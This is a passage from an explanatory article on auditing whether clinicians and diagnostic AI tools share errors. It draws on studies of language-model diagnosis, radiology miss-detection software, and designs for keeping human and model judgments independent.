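The audit's main advantage is that it can distinguish between tools that look identical on average. In this example, the clinician and both tools are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases:

| Group | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 810 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Only the tool wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 10 |

Tool A makes mostly the same mistakes as the clinician, so it could correct at most 20 of the clinician's errors. Tool B could correct 90, but it also gives wrong advice in 90 cases that the clinician would have got right. Its value therefore depends on how well clinicians can tell when to accept its advice over their own judgment. If they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would average 100 errors with either tool, the same number they make without one.

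When only one of the two answers is correct, real clinicians do somewhat better than a coin flip at choosing between their own and a model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians adopted a model's correct answer in 64% of the cases where their own was wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where the model's was wrong. At those rates, clinicians would make about 94 errors with tool A and 74 with tool B.

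### How much overlap researchers have found

Amoei and colleagues know of no published study that has counted the four groups for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The best available figures come from written cases and exam questions.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of cases diagnosed by both physicians and AI models. It includes 40,762 physician answers to 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses for every case. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis 49% of the time, and the models 34% to 54% of the time. When a model left it out, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time.

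Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians who work in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with the textbook and guideline passages it cited. The physician and the system were both right in 473 of the 736 pairs of answers. Only the physician was wrong in 171, only the system in 48, and both in 44.

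The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Test | Physicians wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 29% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Written cases, best model | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Written cases, worst model | 49% | 54% | 34% | 26% |
| Written cases, best model and five physicians' combined list | 22% | 34% | 15% | 7.5% |

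The overlap is 1.3 to 2 times what it would be if physicians and language models made errors independently, so they share many errors, as radiologists and software do with mammograms. It is largest in the bottom row, where five physicians together miss far fewer diagnoses than one, but the models also tend to miss the diagnoses that the five still miss.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but combining any model's list of diagnoses with a single physician's list was more accurate than using the model's alone. Zöller and colleagues found that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they agreed on the leading diagnosis less often than they did overall. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second language model would probably be a less independent check on the first than a physician would be.

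The audit puts all cases in which the doctor and the model are both wrong into one group, but separating those in which they make the same error would be more informative. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the model suspects heart failure, their disagreement may prompt a further test that reveals a blood clot in the lung. If both suspect pneumonia, nobody has a reason to look further.

These figures are a poor guide to the overlap in any particular hospital. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis while the models always gave five, which partly explains why physicians missed half. The models are also old. Newer ones should miss fewer diagnoses, but the pattern in the bottom row suggests that a larger share of their misses may be cases that physicians miss too.

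### Software that looks for a first reader's misses

Some tools are designed to find what a clinician has overlooked. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, which checks a chest X-ray after a radiologist has marked the abnormalities. RADAR draws its own boxes around suspicious areas, discards any that overlap the radiologist's marks, and shows the rest as possible misses. It therefore can't report a small nodule inside a larger area the radiologist has already marked.

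RADAR found 204 of 263 simulated misses (78%), and 44% of its flags were correct. Vutukuri and colleagues created the misses by randomly deleting some of the marks radiologists had made on X-rays, so a radiologist had seen every "missed" abnormality. Real misses are probably harder for both people and software to see, and random deletion removes the shared difficulty that an audit is supposed to measure. No radiologist has yet used RADAR in a published test.

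Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, studied real misses by radiologists at two Dutch hospitals. Commercial software examined 25,104 chest X-rays, compared its findings with the radiologists' signed reports, and flagged 5,289 X-rays. A radiologist employed by the software's maker thought 47 of them contained an important missed finding, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Most were lung nodules, and six were collapsed lungs. One X-ray reported as normal showed a nodule that turned out to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer.

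Only 0.7% of the flags led to a confirmed miss, compared with 44% for RADAR on simulated misses. That is about 150 flags for each miss, but the company's radiologist dismissed most of them at a glance and finished in under five hours, or less than nine minutes per confirmed miss. It is still unclear how many real misses a person discards when reviewing flags at an average of three seconds each, when almost all of them are false.

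This design protects independence well, because the radiologist finishes before the software's findings appear and the software analyses the image separately from the report. Radiologists might still read less carefully if they know that a check will follow, and a study of old reports can't show whether they do. Topff and colleagues also did not have anyone reread the 19,815 X-rays that the software did not flag, so they counted some of the errors that only the radiologist made and none that the radiologist and the software shared.

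### Keeping the two checks separate

Amoei and colleagues expect the independence measured in an audit to decline unless hospitals protect it. They advise clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the model's answer. The reason for this is more to preserve a separate opinion than to gain a proven improvement in accuracy, because Everett's trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear difference in scores between clinicians who judged first and those who saw the model's answer first.

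The clinician's opinion must also be kept from influencing the model. When Lopez and colleagues showed models an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which the model and the expert had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Some of this agreement was an improvement, because the expert's list was correct, but the model's answer was no longer independent evidence. Models repeated 32.1% of a misinformed clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, but this fell to 5.3% when a model was run 20 times and only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs were kept.

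For disagreements, Amoei and colleagues would bring in a second clinician who has not been influenced by either answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated how well this works by recombining decisions from ten existing datasets, four of them on skin cancer or colonoscopy. One person and an AI judged each case separately. If they agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, a second unaided person's answer decided the case. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

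People who saw AI advice that contradicted their answer usually kept their answer. They accepted the advice only 34% of the time when it was right, whereas the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. This was no better than chance, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

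At these rates, the 1,000 cases in the audit example would end with about 80 errors if the clinician saw the tool's answer and about 70 if a second clinician settled the disagreements, compared with 95 for the clinician alone and 75 for the tool alone. The estimate is rough because most of the ten datasets are not medical. It implies that the second clinician would have to review 140 cases to prevent ten more errors. The 15 shared errors remain either way because the calculation assumes that the clinician and the tool gave the same wrong answer in those cases.

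A second clinician is also not fully independent of the first. In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the machine in five of six datasets. The hybrid confirmation tree beat a majority vote of three people while needing 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets. Both papers used decisions people had made without knowing about any disagreement. A consultant who is called only when the doctor and the software disagree will know that the case is contentious, and nobody has tested how that affects the consultant's judgement.

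As a last safeguard, Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals recalculate the four groups on samples from everyday practice and repeat the full audit after any major update. A model can become more accurate on average yet less useful as a check if its remaining errors are increasingly ones that clinicians also make. The newer mammography software came close to this when it improved only on cancers that radiologists had already found. No hospital has yet shown that such monitoring detects a problem in time to prevent harm.

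### Objections to the audit

The most obvious objection to the audit is the amount of work it requires. If reviewers need ten minutes per case, 20,000 cases would take them more than 3,300 hours, not counting the clinicians' time. Amoei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the audit will be hardest when suppliers update their models often. Hospitals could share the work, but they would lose some of the local detail the audit is meant to provide.

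The audit also needs an accurate reference diagnosis for each case, because mistakes in it distort the count of shared errors most. Suppose the reference diagnosis is wrong in 1% of cases. Whenever the clinician and the tool are both right in one of those cases, the audit records a shared error. With the error rates in the example, a clinician and a tool whose errors were independent would then appear to share about 15 errors per 1,000 cases instead of seven. Reviewers can also miss a real shared error, especially if they see only the clinician's notes, as in the Kenyan studies.

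Hospitals can't save money by reviewing only the disagreements, either. To find the 15 shared errors in the example, reviewers would also have to examine the 845 cases in which the clinician and the software were both right.

Clinicians' unaided performance may also change once they have the tool. If they know they will see the model's output, the judgement they record first may become a hasty guess. The tool would then catch more clinician errors, and a hospital that tracked only that number would conclude that the tool had become more valuable. The hospital would also need to track how often clinicians' first judgements are wrong.

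A tool that makes different errors from the clinician helps only if the clinician responds well to its advice. In the dermatology study, the model was right in 171 cases that the physicians had got wrong, but they corrected only 110 of them. With the model's help, the physicians were right in 82.6% of cases, while the model alone was right in 87.5% of the same cases.

The cited text often persuaded them. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought a citation supported the model's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support did so in two of 25. The numbers are small, and physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because they already found the answer convincing. But an audit of answers given separately would miss this effect, because the clinicians never see the model's reasons. Amoei and colleagues would therefore repeat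 the audit with clinicians using the tool, to measure how often they give up a right answer for a wrong one.
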